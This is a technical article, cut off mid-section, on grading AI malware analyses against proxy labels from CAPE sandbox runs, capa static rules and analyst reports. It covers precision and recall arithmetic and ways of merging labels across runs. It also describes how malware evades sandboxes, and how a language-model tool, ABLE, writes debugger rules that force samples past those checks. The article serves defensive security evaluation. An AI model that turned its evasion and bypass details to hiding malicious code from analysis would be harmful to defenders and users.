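# Judging AI analyses of real malware with sandbox traces, capa rules and analyst reports as reference labels

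## Why real malware comes without verified labels

Malware analysis means finding out what a malicious program does. Security companies, incident responders and academic researchers mostly work from the compiled program, without the source code, and they increasingly use large language models for part of the analysis. A model receives the file, or code that a tool has recovered from it, and describes what the program does.

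An evaluator then has to judge whether that account is right, usually by breaking it into claims, single checkable statements such as "this file installs itself to run at logon", and checking each one against a list of reference labels. A reference label is a statement about the same file that the evaluation treats as correct when grading the model. Analysts call the file a sample and identify it by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from its contents, so two people who quote the same hash are discussing the same bytes.

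Some tasks in reverse engineering, the recovery of a program's structure and behaviour from its compiled form, come with such a list built in. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a short secret called a flag inside a program, and a script can check whether the model has found it. According to *Reveree* (2026), a framework for diagnosing reverse-engineering agents, this is the common way to measure such agents. Models now do very well where a machine can check the answer. On SRE-Bench, a benchmark built from private programs, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the challenges in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI figures relayed in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026).

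Unlike a capture-the-flag challenge, real malware contains no flag that confirms a correct analysis. The people who wrote it know what it does but have good reason not to disclose it. This matters more as models improve, because when a model solves nearly every task with a checkable answer, a poor score on real malware may well be due to flaws in the evaluator's reference labels.

### What the compiled file leaves out

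Source code has named functions and comments that explain what the programmer intended. A compiler turns it into a binary made of machine instructions, and malware authors release only the binary, usually after stripping out the names. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, note that reverse engineers typically have no source code, no developers to question and no internal documentation. Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, show a function from a Windows sample whose only name is an address, sub_4016A0. An analyst has to work out from the instructions that it removes the hooks through which security software watches other programs. The compiler also mixes the author's code with helper functions and library code. Alina, a program that attacks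 shop payment terminals, has 121 functions in its source and 4,474 in its binary.

Xuan and colleagues could count both because Alina's source had leaked. They compiled and stripped the programs from 18 leaked projects, then labelled the functions by reading the source, which gave 210 pairs, each matching a function to an attack technique. Evaluators would like labels like these for every sample, but source code leaks by accident, so they can't rely on having it for this month's malware.

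Many malware authors also pack their programs, which means compressing or encrypting the code so that it becomes readable only when the program runs. The file on disk then holds a small unpacking routine and a block of data that looks like noise. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, assembled a benchmark of 230 malicious Android apps and found 41 of them packed. Another 62 were obfuscated, with mangled names or encoded text. The team did not assess obfuscation in the packed apps because packing already hid the main payload, the part that does the harm.

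A malware sample may not contain the payload. Attackers often deliver malware in stages, with each piece of code fetching or launching the next, so the sample in an evaluator's collection may be a downloader that does little except fetch something else. Analysts also cannot always study a later stage by itself. *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 professionals, one of whom explained that a second stage often needs its downloader to load it, and that someone who runs it separately "may just get a file that doesn't execute". So a statement that is true of an attack can be false of the one sample whose hash the evaluator holds.

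Experts can overcome most of this, but it takes a long time. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) cites an average of ten hours for one analyst to fully analyse a previously unseen sample, and practitioners' reports that a single file can take days to weeks. At ten hours each, the 230 apps in the Android benchmark would take one person 2,300 hours, more than a working year, before anybody checked the results. Joyce and colleagues knew of no reference dataset whose makers had analysed every sample themselves.

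Professional analysts rarely produce the complete list of behaviors an evaluator wants, because they stop when they have what the job requires. Most of the analysts Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed handled 5 to 20 samples a week, which leaves two to eight hours for each in a 40-hour week. One collected only hashes, network addresses and domain names, in order to block them. The 16 reverse engineers studied by Votipka and colleagues had spent from several hours to weeks on the programs they demonstrated, but they reviewed in detail only the parts they thought most likely to be worth the effort.

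AI is reducing the effort this work takes. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code from the binary of a backdoor used by the espionage group Turla. This helps analysts more than evaluators, because the rebuilt source is itself a model's interpretation of the binary. Until a person has verified it, comparing another model's analysis with it only measures whether the two models agree.

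### The substitutes

Evaluators therefore take their labels from tools and documents. These are proxy labels, meaning reference labels that do not come from a verified examination of the sample. The tools use static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, or dynamic analysis, which runs the program in a controlled setting and monitors its actions.

The standard tool for dynamic analysis is a sandbox, an isolated machine where software records what a sample does as it runs. In *What Malware Actually Does*, Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026) used the open-source sandbox CAPE on a virtual Windows 10 computer, which they restored to the same clean state before each sample. CAPE recorded the processes each sample started, the files and system settings it touched, the Windows functions it called and its network traffic. Each record covers one run on one machine, and Küchler,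 Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Does Every Second Count?* that a run can end before the malicious behaviour begins.

For static analysis, evaluators often use capa, an open-source tool from the FLARE team at the security company Mandiant. Experts write rules that describe how a capability tends to look in code, and capa lists the capabilities whose rules a program matches.

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the non-profit MITRE. It has more than 200 numbered techniques, such as T1055, Process Injection (running one's own code inside another program's process). The numbers give evaluators a shared vocabulary, since a sandbox, a rule and a human analyst can all report the same technique. MITRE also lists the techniques that analysts have documented for many malware families. Joyce and colleagues define a family as a collection of malicious files that derive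 from common source code. Xuan and colleagues did not use MITRE's family lists as labels for single samples, because binaries of one family may implement different subsets of the listed techniques.

Reports by human analysts carry the most authority. Security companies publish hundreds a year, mainly as blog posts and white papers, and many include the hashes of the files the analysts examined. However, few samples have their own report, because analysts often write about a whole family at once. Zheng and colleagues had 62 reports for their 230 apps.

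### Three questions about one sample

These substitutes disagree with one another even when none of them contains a mistake, because "what does this sample do?" can mean three things:

- What can the code do? The answer is a list of capabilities, whether or not any of them operates in a given run.
- What did the sample do in one recorded run? The answer is its observed behaviour.
- What did the attackers do with it? The answer is a piece of history, about victims as much as about code.

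Working analysts ask all three questions. In interviews by Yong Wong and colleagues, one analyst described clients who want to know whether a program can log keystrokes or take screenshots. Another checks whether a program drops files or contacts a domain. A group of seven tracks attackers' methods across whole campaigns.

Knowing what a program can do does not establish how it was used. An Android app with permission to read text messages could steal them, but so could any ordinary messaging app. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) stresses that visible permissions and sensitive function calls do not by themselves prove abuse. Malware that can cause harm may also never reach a victim. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, analysed 405 malware samples with links to AI and found that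 only 12 had reached production endpoints, meaning computers in real use. For the other 393, an evaluator could list capabilities and perhaps sandbox behaviour, but would have no known victim to describe.

An invented sample, Magpie, shows how the answers differ. Magpie is a Windows program that steals the passwords saved in a browser, but only when a browser is open and its own server responds. Its operators mailed it to the staff of an accounting firm, collected passwords for a month and used them to read the firm's mail. A year later, an evaluator runs Magpie in a sandbox with no browser open, and the server is gone.

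| True statement about Magpie | The code can do it | The sandbox run showed it | It happened in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets itself to run at logon | yes | yes | yes |
| Lists the running programs | yes | yes | yes |
| Reads the computer's name | yes | yes | yes |
| Tries to contact its server | yes | yes | yes |
| Reads passwords saved in the browser | yes | no | yes |
| Sends the passwords to its server | yes | no | yes |
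| Takes screenshots on command | yes | no | no |
| Deletes itself on command | yes | no | no |
| Reached the victim by e-mail | no | no | yes |
| Operators read the victim's mail with stolen passwords | no | no | yes |

Every column is correct, but only four statements appear in all of them. The sandbox column is missing the theft, which is Magpie's purpose. The last two rows are missing from the code because they describe what people did around the program. Real malware also has conditions like Magpie's. The function that Xuan and colleagues found behind the name sub_4016A0 acts only in particular circumstances, such as inside a protected browser process, so an ordinary sandbox run may never trigger it.

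### What a missing entry means

Suppose a model claims that Magpie sends passwords to a server, but the evaluator's list, which comes from the sandbox, has no such entry. The behaviour could be absent from the sample, which would make the claim false. Here it is only unobserved, because the sample contains the code but the run never reached it. A behaviour can also be unrecorded, because an analyst overlooked it or had no reason to write it down. The list alone doesn't show which of these explains a missing entry.

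Both kinds of misleading blank are common. Andam and colleagues submitted 200 samples of Phorpiex, a botnet family, to their sandbox and got no usable traces, because the programs briefly checked their surroundings and quit within seconds. They got usable traces from 61 of 65 samples of Vidar, a family of password stealers. An evaluator who took a missing trace to mean that a program has no behavior would conclude that Phorpiex does nothing, and would mark every correct claim about it as an error.

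The evidence that reference labels omit real behaviour comes from human reports. Xuan and colleagues ran their tool, TTPDetect, on two samples whose published expert reports named ATT&CK techniques. The tool found 24 techniques that the reports did not mention, and human reviewers confirmed 21 of them. Two samples are very few, and developers are not the most neutral judges of their own tool. But if the confirmations are even roughly right, the report writers left out most of those 24 techniques even though the samples used them.

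### Marking ten claims

Evaluators turn the comparison into numbers with two measures. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match the reference list. Recall is the share of the list that the model's claims cover. A claim with no match in the list is a false positive, and a list entry that the model missed is a false negative. If P is the set of claims and G the reference list, then

precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|  and  recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|,

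where P ∩ G is the set of items in both and the bars count the items in a set.

Suppose a model reads Magpie's code and makes ten claims about what it can do. Seven are correct and cover every capability in the table except self-deletion, which is a false negative. The other three are false positives, since Magpie does not record keystrokes, encrypt files or spread to other machines. Against the list of what the code can do, precision is 7/10, or 70%, and recall is 7/8, or 87.5%.

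Now the evaluator scores the same answer against the sandbox column. Four claims match, so precision drops to 40% while recall rises to 100%. Three of the six false positives are true of the code, including both halves of the password theft. Against the attack column, six claims match, so precision is 60% and recall is 75%. The screenshot claim now counts as a false positive, because Magpie can take screenshots but its operators never wanted them. The two entries the model misses, the e-mail and the reading of the firm's mail, are ones nobody could learn from the file.

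Published evaluations involve the same arithmetic. Qian and colleagues scored several systems on 20 Android samples and used the techniques documented for each sample's family as G. They call this a proxy, because true labels for each sample would require experts to reverse-engineer every app. Their formula counts any technique outside the family's list as a false positive, even if the app contains it. Precision and recall computed against proxy labels are apparent precision and apparent recall, and they can differ greatly from the true values. On its two samples with expert reports, TTPDetect named 30 techniques. Human reviewers accepted 27 of them, a precision of 90%, but the reports contained six, so an evaluator using only the reports would have calculated a precision of 20%.

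## Taking labels from sandbox runs

Of the substitutes, a sandbox run gives the most direct evidence, because everything in its log happened on some machine. But a raw log is too long and detailed to compare with a model's claims. In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2021, Küchler and colleagues ran 100,000 files and recorded 205 million system calls (requests from a program to the operating system, such as to open a file), or about 2,000 per file. Software has to reduce those 2,000 calls to perhaps a dozen statements such as "sets itself to run at logon". Some label errors arise because the run triggers only part of what a sample can do, and others come from the rules that interpret the log.

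### From a running file to a technique number

A sandbox operator first builds a virtual computer, a program that simulates a real one, and chooses its version of Windows, memory, installed software and network access. These choices vary widely. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) used Windows 7 machines with one processor and 2 GB of memory, filled with documents and spreadsheets to look like office computers. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) used Windows 10 with eight processors and 8 GB of memory.

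The sandbox then starts the sample and follows it, along with any processes it launches, until the sample exits or time runs out. CAPE records from inside the virtual computer, where it can log a call together with its meaning, such as the name of the file, but malware can notice a recorder there more easily than one outside. Küchler and colleagues recorded from outside, so they got the details of each call as bare numbers and had to search the machine's memory to find which file or network address a number stood for.

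Next, software groups the calls into actions: files created, processes started, addresses contacted, and changes to the registry (where Windows keeps its settings). *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, a 2021 USENIX Security conference paper by Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, reports about 150 actions in an average run, 39 of them file creations.

Behaviour signatures turn the actions into labels. Each signature is a rule that fires when the log contains a particular pattern, and capa can do similar matching on sandbox logs. Whoever writes a signature can attach ATT&CK numbers to it, and every sample that triggers the signature is given those numbers. A technique number in a sandbox report is therefore a judgement that somebody made without seeing the sample.

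Avllazagaj and colleagues reprint a rule from Sigma, a public collection of rules for searching logs, that can be used to follow one event from start to finish. For example, a sample might start PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, with options that stop it from prompting the user and make it ignore the policy that restricts scripts.

1. The sandbox logs a process creation, with the name of the new program and the full command line.
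2. The rule considers only process creations on Windows, and compares each command line with a short text pattern that contains those two options. This one matches.
3. The rule carries the tag T1086, which was ATT&CK's number for PowerShell when its author wrote it in 2018 (MITRE has since moved the technique to T1059.001).
4. The evaluator's list gains an entry for the sample's hash: uses PowerShell, T1086.

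The entry is true, but it leaves out the log's command line and any hint of what the script was for. The rule also has a severity of "critical" and a second tag, G0016, which is MITRE's number for the espionage group APT29. A program that copied every tag would attribute the sample to APT29 based on two options that any system administrator could type. The rule's author wrote only "unknown" in the field for known false positives.

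### Behaviour that the run never reaches

Küchler and colleagues estimated how much of each sample's code a run executes by comparing the instructions that ran with all the code they could find in the program's memory. A single run typically covered between 10% and 40%. The rest includes plenty of code for rare errors and unused options, not just malicious behaviour, but labels from one run still describe only a minority of the program.

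Sandbox runs can miss behaviour, partly because some malware checks where it is running. Maffia and colleagues built a tool that recognises 53 known techniques for detecting or hindering analysis. It also defeats the techniques that would have exposed their own set-up, so that a sample keeps running and reveals its later checks. They applied it to 183,340 Windows files. Among the malware samples that started, 32% of those from 2016 and 40% of those from 2020 used at least one of the techniques, compared with 8% of harmless programs.

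These figures overstate the share of malware that would hide from a sandbox. Much of the growth came from checks for a debugger, a tool analysts use to step through code, while checks for a virtual machine became rarer. Maffia and colleagues suspect that criminals no longer want to skip virtual machines because so many companies now run their real servers on them. But when a check does detect the sandbox, the trace can miss almost everything the malware would do. In 73% of the malware, only 10% of the calls that changed files or settings or opened connections came before the first check, and 77% came after the last.

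Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues (2018), in *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques*, separate malware that tries to recognise a sandbox from malware that doesn't need to, because it simply waits or acts only under certain conditions. Disguising the sandbox better helps only with the first kind. StealC, a program that steals stored information, uses both approaches. According to Sui and colleagues, it checks the amount of memory and the system language, and it compares the date with an expiry date in its code, because its makers rent it out under a licence. In the copy they examined, the licence ended in April 2023, so even a sandbox that imitated a victim's computer perfectly would record no theft today.

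#### Servers that have gone

Malware often waits for commands from a server, and without the server it has nothing to do. Of the samples that ran for the full 15 minutes in the study by Küchler and colleagues, 22% kept contacting remote machines the whole time, and about half of those received commands and acted on them in repeating patterns. Küchler and colleagues analysed each file on the day it first appeared, so that its infrastructure would probably still be up, and they expect older samples to quit sooner. Avllazagaj and colleagues saw one program lose part of its behaviour this way in April 2018. It kept working with local files, but from about the second week of the month it could no longer download other programs. A sandbox run in March would therefore have produced a label for downloading programs that a run in May would have missed. Evaluators often work with samples that are months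 or years old, so they probably lose more labels this way than Küchler and colleagues did.

#### Runs that end too early

Short runs seem to explain little of what sandbox traces miss. Küchler and colleagues let every sample run for up to 15 minutes, and 98% of all the code that ran in that time had already run within the first two minutes. Samples kept making system calls at a steady rate, but mainly by repeating themselves, as ransomware does when it encrypts one file after another. The recording equipment made programs run between 1.4 and 3.7 times slower than in an ordinary sandbox, so an ordinary sandbox would probably reach the same code even sooner.

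The 98% refers to code that ran on that one machine, and leaves out 8,402 of the 86,019 malicious files because they did too little to count as having run. Some malware also sleeps until the analysis ends. About 3% of the malicious samples requested pauses totalling more than three minutes. To see how long companies let a sample run, Küchler and colleagues wrote a harmless program that contacted them every ten seconds and submitted it to online analysis services. It ran in 32 sandboxes for between 30 seconds and four minutes, and only four sandboxes skipped the program's pauses.

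The newest measurement gives a similar result. In *The rhythm of execution*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) related run time to behaviour within the ATT&CK framework. They used more than 110,000 samples, according to the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Optimizing Sandbox Execution Time to Improve Cyber Threat Intelligence Collection* (2026). They put the probability of learning anything new at 0.092 after three minutes and 0.074 after five. The two extra minutes bring little gain, but the remaining chance of about one in fourteen is not negligible if the evaluator treats every missing entry as proof of absence.

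Network addresses are the main exception. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Christian Rossow and colleagues ran samples for up to an hour. The first five minutes revealed 95% of the network protocols but only 23.6% of the addresses that the samples contacted. So a short run can support the label "communicates over the web" and still miss most of the servers a sample contacts.

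#### Machines that lack something

Many samples need something that the sandbox lacks. Blackmoon, a family that steals banking credentials, accounted for 3,911 of the files that Küchler and colleagues ran. It tries to inject its code into particular programs and stops if none of them is running. None was running in their sandbox, so the log doesn't include the injection, which is the malware's central act. At least a fifth of their long-running malicious samples used windows and message boxes, and basic simulated clicks may not give the response these programs wait for. Other files exit because they were run without the right command-line arguments or because a library is missing. In the study by Maffia and colleagues, 15% of the malware and half of the harmless programs never started. Most of those harmless programs lacked libraries that an installer would have added.

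The labels also depend on the sandbox's version of Windows. Avllazagaj and colleagues describe a sample of the worm Ramnit that exploits a weakness in Windows 7 to gain higher privileges, but only if it starts with ordinary user rights on a vulnerable machine. A sandbox that runs Windows 10, or runs the sample as administrator, would give no label for privilege escalation for this sample.

Later stages of malware complicate labelling whether or not they run. If a downloader's server is dead, the log contains one failed connection and nothing else. If the server answers, the downloader fetches and starts a second program, and the sandbox normally lists the behaviour of both under the downloader's hash. A model that reads only the downloader's code can't know, for example, that the second program takes screenshots. Evaluators asking what the code can do should therefore keep each process's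 log separate and attach a label only to the file whose code performed the action. This fails when a sample moves its code into a process it did not start. Küchler and colleagues tracked only the sample and its descendant processes, and found that 2% of samples escaped tracking this way.

#### How much the machine matters

All these causes make one machine's log differ from another's, and Avllazagaj and colleagues measured their total effect outside the laboratory. They obtained 7.6 million records of program runs, which an antivirus company had collected from 5.4 million real Windows computers during 2018. The records cover 2,424 malware samples and 22,443 harmless programs, each seen on at least ten computers. For every program, they calculated the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the number of actions across machines. The median gap was 59 actions for malware and 8 for harmless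 programs. For at least half of the malware, 30% of the actions in one run did not appear on other machines.

An evaluator can discount these numbers somewhat, because much of the variation doesn't affect the labels. Many samples generate a new file name on each computer, and a program that creates four files on one machine and forty on another still gets the same technique number. The missing downloads and the unused attack on Windows 7, however, do change the list of techniques. Avllazagaj and colleagues had no network data, and they expect network behaviour to vary even more.

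### Labels for ordinary behaviour

The opposite mistake is a label for something that the sample did not do, or did for an innocent reason. According to *Sandbox scores are not an antivirus replacement* (2024), an article from the German antivirus company G DATA, sandboxes sometimes flag games as keyloggers because games have to read the keyboard. In such a case the log entry is correct but the signature's name is wrong. The article proposes calling these matches "interesting indicators" instead of malware behaviour.

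People do draw the wrong conclusion from sandbox signatures. G DATA's *An honest mistake* (2025) gives the cautionary example of someone who announced on Twitter that a cheap network adapter contained malware and attached a sandbox analysis as proof. An evaluator who converts signatures into reference labels without checking them makes the same inference hundreds of times, where no one sees it.

Maffia and colleagues provide the best measurement of how often a suspicious sign is innocent. The four most common signs of evasion in their data were checks of the computer's uptime, whether the processor is virtual, the position of the mouse pointer and the number of processors. They ran 10,000 active samples that used the most common techniques, once with a countermeasure that gave the program reassuring answers and once without it. A sample that used the check to hide should behave differently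 in the two runs. With these four signs, 92% of the samples behaved the same both times. Signs that a program was looking for a debugger were much more reliable, with only 4% of samples behaving the same in both runs.

The signs have ordinary causes. Programs read the time since start-up to estimate how long a task will take, and the pointer's position to open a menu beside it. Microsoft's C++ compiler inserts the processor instruction into the start-up code of the programs it builds, so a program can show that sign even if its author didn't write the code that causes it. Maffia and colleagues dropped all four signs from their statistics. Otherwise, more than half of the files in each of their datasets, including harmless programs, would have counted as evasive. The test isn't perfect, because a sample might make a check and pass it either way, but a label for sandbox evasion that rests on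 one of these signs is probably wrong far more often than right.

Windows also creates named locks when a program uses certain internet functions, and these appear in the log as if the sample had chosen them. Avllazagaj and colleagues found two such locks in the records of a Glupteba sample on only half of the computers, while a lock with a random-looking name that belonged to the malware appeared on all of them.

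Better rules can remove some of these errors. Maffia and colleagues built a tool that counts a check only if the request comes from the sample's own code, or from code the sample has loaded or inserted elsewhere, and ignores requests from Windows libraries. Malware overwrites the header of its own file in memory to frustrate analysts. The researchers noticed that many harmless programs also write to their own headers during start-up but put back the same values, so their rule fires only when the values change.

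Few sandbox signatures come with a test like this. None of these studies measures what share of all the technique labels from an ordinary sandbox is false, so an evaluator has to check a sample by hand to find out.

### Forcing a sample past its checks

When environment checks hide a sample's behaviour, analysts can make the sample skip them, which they have long done by hand. In May 2026 Sui and colleagues presented ABLE, which uses a language model to do this. CAPE first records the instructions the sample executed before it quit. The model looks for the check that led to the exit and writes a rule specifying where CAPE's debugger should intervene. The sandbox then runs the sample again with that rule. If nothing new appears, the model receives the outcome and tries again, for up to three rounds in total.

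Sui and colleagues tested ABLE on 334 samples from 2020 to 2024 that other tools had marked as evasive, and reported success on 264 of them, or 79%. Several details of the design make that figure less impressive than it sounds:

- It pools 16 set-ups, each a combination of one of four small open-weight models with one of four styles of prompt. The best single set-up succeeded on 92 samples, or 27.5%.
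- Success means that the rule took effect, the run did not crash and at least one signature fired that was absent from the baseline. The commonest new signature, in 109 samples, was a query of the keyboard layout. Malware uses that to avoid certain countries, but ordinary programs that handle typing do it as well.
- The baseline was whichever of at least four normal runs triggered the most signatures, and not the combined list from all of them. A signature that had fired only in one of the other normal runs would therefore count as newly exposed.
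- ABLE made 13,778 runs, or 41 per sample. If some signature fires by chance in one run out of 50, it has a 56% chance of firing at least once in 41 runs. Sui and colleagues do not report a control in which they simply ran the samples that many times without any rules.

Still, individual cases suggest that ABLE exposed real behaviour. A sample that installs the malware RedLine or Amadey deleted a file belonging to a scheduled task, which the public reports on MalwareBazaar and VirusTotal did not mention. A SystemBC sample began scanning and contacting network addresses. The ordinary CAPE run had missed these, but Joe Sandbox, a commercial product, had already reported matching addresses. Of the 82 kinds of signature that ABLE exposed in at least one sample, only four had never fired in any baseline run.

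Sui and colleagues also report 47% more family identifications than the best existing platform, 712 against 484 for the 15 most common families. With 334 samples, 712 identifications average more than two per sample. Some malware does carry other malware, but without verified families the extra names could just as easily be mistakes.

Evaluators should treat labels from a forced run as evidence of what the code can do. If StealC is made to skip its licence check, it will contact its server in the sandbox, but without the skip the same copy would do nothing on a real computer whose clock is past April 2023. Skipping instructions can also leave a program in a state its author never intended. Anyone who adds these labels to a list of observed behaviour should mark them, to keep what the code can do separate from what it does when it isn't forced.

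### How many runs, and which labels to keep

The studies mostly agree that using different machines helps more than longer runs. Avllazagaj and colleagues tested how many computers an analyst needs data from to recognise the same sample elsewhere by fragments of text, such as parts of file names. File names from one computer covered 82% of the other runs on average. Coverage stopped improving after three computers for file names, four for command lines and seven for file paths, and the researchers recommend using between three and seven. Technique labels are coarser than file names, so three may be enough, though none of these studies checked this. The machines have to differ in Windows version, user rights, installed programs and signs of use, because three copies of the same saved machine mostly miss the same behaviour.

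They also advise running the sample again about three weeks later, but found that a second date adds less than a second machine. This advice is hard to follow for old samples because the servers they contact have usually gone. A stored report from the week when the sample first appeared may include behaviour that a new run can't reproduce. Küchler and colleagues recommend running samples for two minutes, adjusted for the speed of the equipment. Running for five minutes with the pauses skipped adds only a few minutes and gives slow-starting samples more time to act. Only evaluators who want network addresses have a good reason to run samples for much longer.

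Then the runs have to become one list. Taking the union means keeping every label that appears in any run, while a majority rule keeps those that appear in more than half. If a label has a probability p of appearing in each of n independent runs, the union includes it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With three sandbox runs, the labels can be the union of all behaviours reported or only those reported in a majority of runs. A real behaviour that shows up in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of entering the union but only a 22% chance of entering the majority list. A signature that misfires in 5% of runs has a 14% chance of entering the union and less than a 1% chance of entering the majority list. Compared with a single run, the union therefore tends to recover missing labels but add false ones, while the majority list tends to remove false labels but lose real behaviours that appear infrequently.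 Neither method removes a signature that misfires every time, such as a keylogging signature on a game that reads the keyboard.

The invented sample Magpie shows why it matters which runs go into the vote. Its code has eight capabilities. The evaluator runs it three times on a plain machine and three times on a machine with an open browser and a stand-in server that responds. Magpie shows four capabilities on the plain machine, and on the other it also reads and sends the passwords. Its installer has a text box, which triggers a keylogging signature in all six runs. In one run, a Windows background process triggers a signature for process injection.

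| Rule for keeping a label | True labels | False labels | Share of labels that are true | Share of the 8 capabilities covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six runs | 6 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| More than half of the six runs | 4 | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| More than half of the runs on either machine | 6 | 1 | 86% | 75% |

A majority vote over all six runs drops the password theft, which appears in only three. It is better to take a majority vote among runs on the same machine, then the union across machines, because differences between runs on one machine are mostly accidental, while differences between machines are often real. No rule recovers screenshots or self-deletion, because nobody sends Magpie the commands that trigger them.

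The remaining label errors can also cancel out in a model's score and go unnoticed. The model that made ten claims about Magpie got seven right. It also scores seven out of ten against the union of all six runs, but two of its claims are graded incorrectly. Its false claim about recording keystrokes is marked right because it matches the false label, and its true claim about screenshots is marked wrong because it matches no label.

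Whatever the rule, the evaluator should store each label with the machine, date and log entry behind it, so that somebody can later apply a different rule or look up a disputed case. Runs in which almost nothing happened, like those of Phorpiex, are no evidence either way and need separate treatment. An evaluator can pick them out with a threshold similar to that of Küchler and colleagues, who set aside any file that made fewer than 50 meaningful system calls or executed fewer than 4,000 blocks of code.

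## Taking labels from capa rules

Because capa reads a program's code without running it, it can find capabilities that no sandbox run of Magpie triggered, such as screenshots and self-deletion. It also gives an address for each match, so a person can look at the instructions behind a label. However, capa reports only capabilities that somebody has written a rule for. It began with 260 rules and had more than 570 by July 2021, according to Ballenthin, Raabe and colleagues (2021) in *capa 2.0*. The project's home page, Mandiant's *capa*, gave a total of more than 890 at the end of 2024.

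### How capa arrives at a label

capa starts by passing the file to a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into readable instructions. The disassembler divides the program into functions and each function into basic blocks. A basic block is a run of instructions that execute one after another, because only the last one can jump elsewhere. Elhamer (2025), in *Detecting malware capabilities in superblocks using static binary analysis*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, describes what happens next.

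capa extracts features from each instruction, such as its type, the Windows function it calls, and any number or text string it uses. Some features belong to larger units, such as a loop in a function or the functions a file imports. A basic block has all the features of its instructions, and a function has all the features of its blocks. capa calls these levels scopes.

A rule is a short text file. Its main part is a logical expression built from "and", "or" and counts, for example "calls a function that allocates memory, and uses the number 4". A rule can also require another rule to match in the same place. The file also gives the rule's name, authors and scope, and often a reference to ATT&CK or to the Malware Behavior Catalog (MBC), a similar catalogue of small pieces of program behaviour. For a rule with function scope, capa checks whether each function's features satisfy the expression.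 If at least one function does, the whole file gets the label.

Like the tags on sandbox signatures, the references in a capa rule are fixed text that the rule's author chose before seeing the sample. Many rules have no ATT&CK number. Elhamer reprints a rule for allocating readable and writable memory that has only an MBC entry, C0007. Leaving out an ATT&CK number is sensible there, because nearly every program allocates memory. In 2021 a little more than half of the rules had an ATT&CK number, so an evaluator who keeps only technique numbers discards a large part of the output.

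### One rule on two functions

Malware authors often encrypt data with RC4, an old cipher that takes only a few lines of code. It generates a stream of pseudo-random bytes and combines each one with a byte of data through XOR, a basic operation on bits. Elhamer examined capa's rule for the part that generates the stream. The rule has function scope and matches a function that meets five conditions:

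- It contains exactly one XOR instruction, leaving out those that only set a register to zero.
- It calculates modulo 256, or has at least four `movzx` instructions, which copy a small value such as a byte into a larger register.
- It has no more than four calls.
- It consists of 4 to 50 basic blocks.
- It contains a loop.

A plain RC4 routine meets all five conditions, and capa reports RC4 encryption at that function's address. If the compiler unrolls the loop, repeating its body four times so that the program jumps less often, the function has four XORs. It then fails the first condition, so capa reports nothing, although the cipher is the same.

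Elhamer also found the rule matching in AgentService.exe, which is part of Windows. The matching function was `wmemcmp`, a standard C routine that compares two pieces of text. It has a loop and enough `movzx` instructions, but they are far apart and unrelated. The rule matches anyway because it only requires them to be in the same function.

Elhamer's remedy was a new scope called the superblock, a chain of basic blocks that follow directly on one another. The rewritten rule requires the XOR and either the modulo calculation or the `movzx` instructions to be in one superblock. It rejects `wmemcmp` and still matches three malware samples that contain RC4, but those matches were likely because the original rule listed the same samples as examples. The new rule also drops the limits on XORs, calls and blocks, so it might match other ciphers, and the four files tested are too few to show whether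 it does.

### Behaviour that capa misses

Packing is the biggest problem when taking labels from capa. capa checks whether a file is packed and, according to Elhamer, stops if it is. A script that runs capa on thousands of samples may then store an empty list for that file, just as it would for a program with no capabilities. Evaluators should record such files as unanalysed.

capa can also miss calls in files that are not packed. A program normally names the Windows functions it uses, and capa recognises calls by those names. Malware often avoids this by looking up the addresses while it runs, so the disassembler shows only a call to whatever address is stored in memory. Since version 7.2, capa can use the names that an analyst has worked out and entered in IDA, a commercial disassembler, according to the release notes collected in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of flare-capa*. The same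 file can therefore yield more labels after somebody has studied it than before.

Elhamer's thesis is mainly about another cause, ordinary error checking. Programmers often call one Windows function, check whether it failed, and then call the next. The check ends the basic block, so a rule with basic-block scope that needs both calls can't match. Elhamer shows this with a small file server whose three set-up calls fall into three consecutive blocks. Rule authors can avoid the problem by choosing function scope, but in a large function the rule may then match on a combination of unrelated features, as in `wmemcmp`. The superblock is a scope between the basic block and the function. In June 2025 it was awaiting approval from capa's maintainers, and the release notes up to version 9.2.1 do not list it.

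Many behaviours have no capa rule, or have one that covers only some ways of doing them. Users report such gaps in the issue tracker for capa's official rules. One issue, *false negative for screenshot* (2025), describes a program in which the screenshot rule failed, and suggests adding calls from GDI+, another Windows drawing library. The issue was still open in September 2026. If Magpie took its screenshots through GDI+, a model that correctly reported them could be marked wrong against capa labels, just as it was against the sandbox.

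#### Malware in uncommon languages

To measure misses, a researcher has to know what each file contains. Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit*, knew because they wrote the programs themselves. They built each of two well-known malicious payloads with 50 compilers and packagers covering 39 programming languages, which made 100 Windows programs, and added no obfuscation. One payload opens a remote command line through PowerShell. The other copies shellcode, a small block of raw machine code, into memory and runs it.

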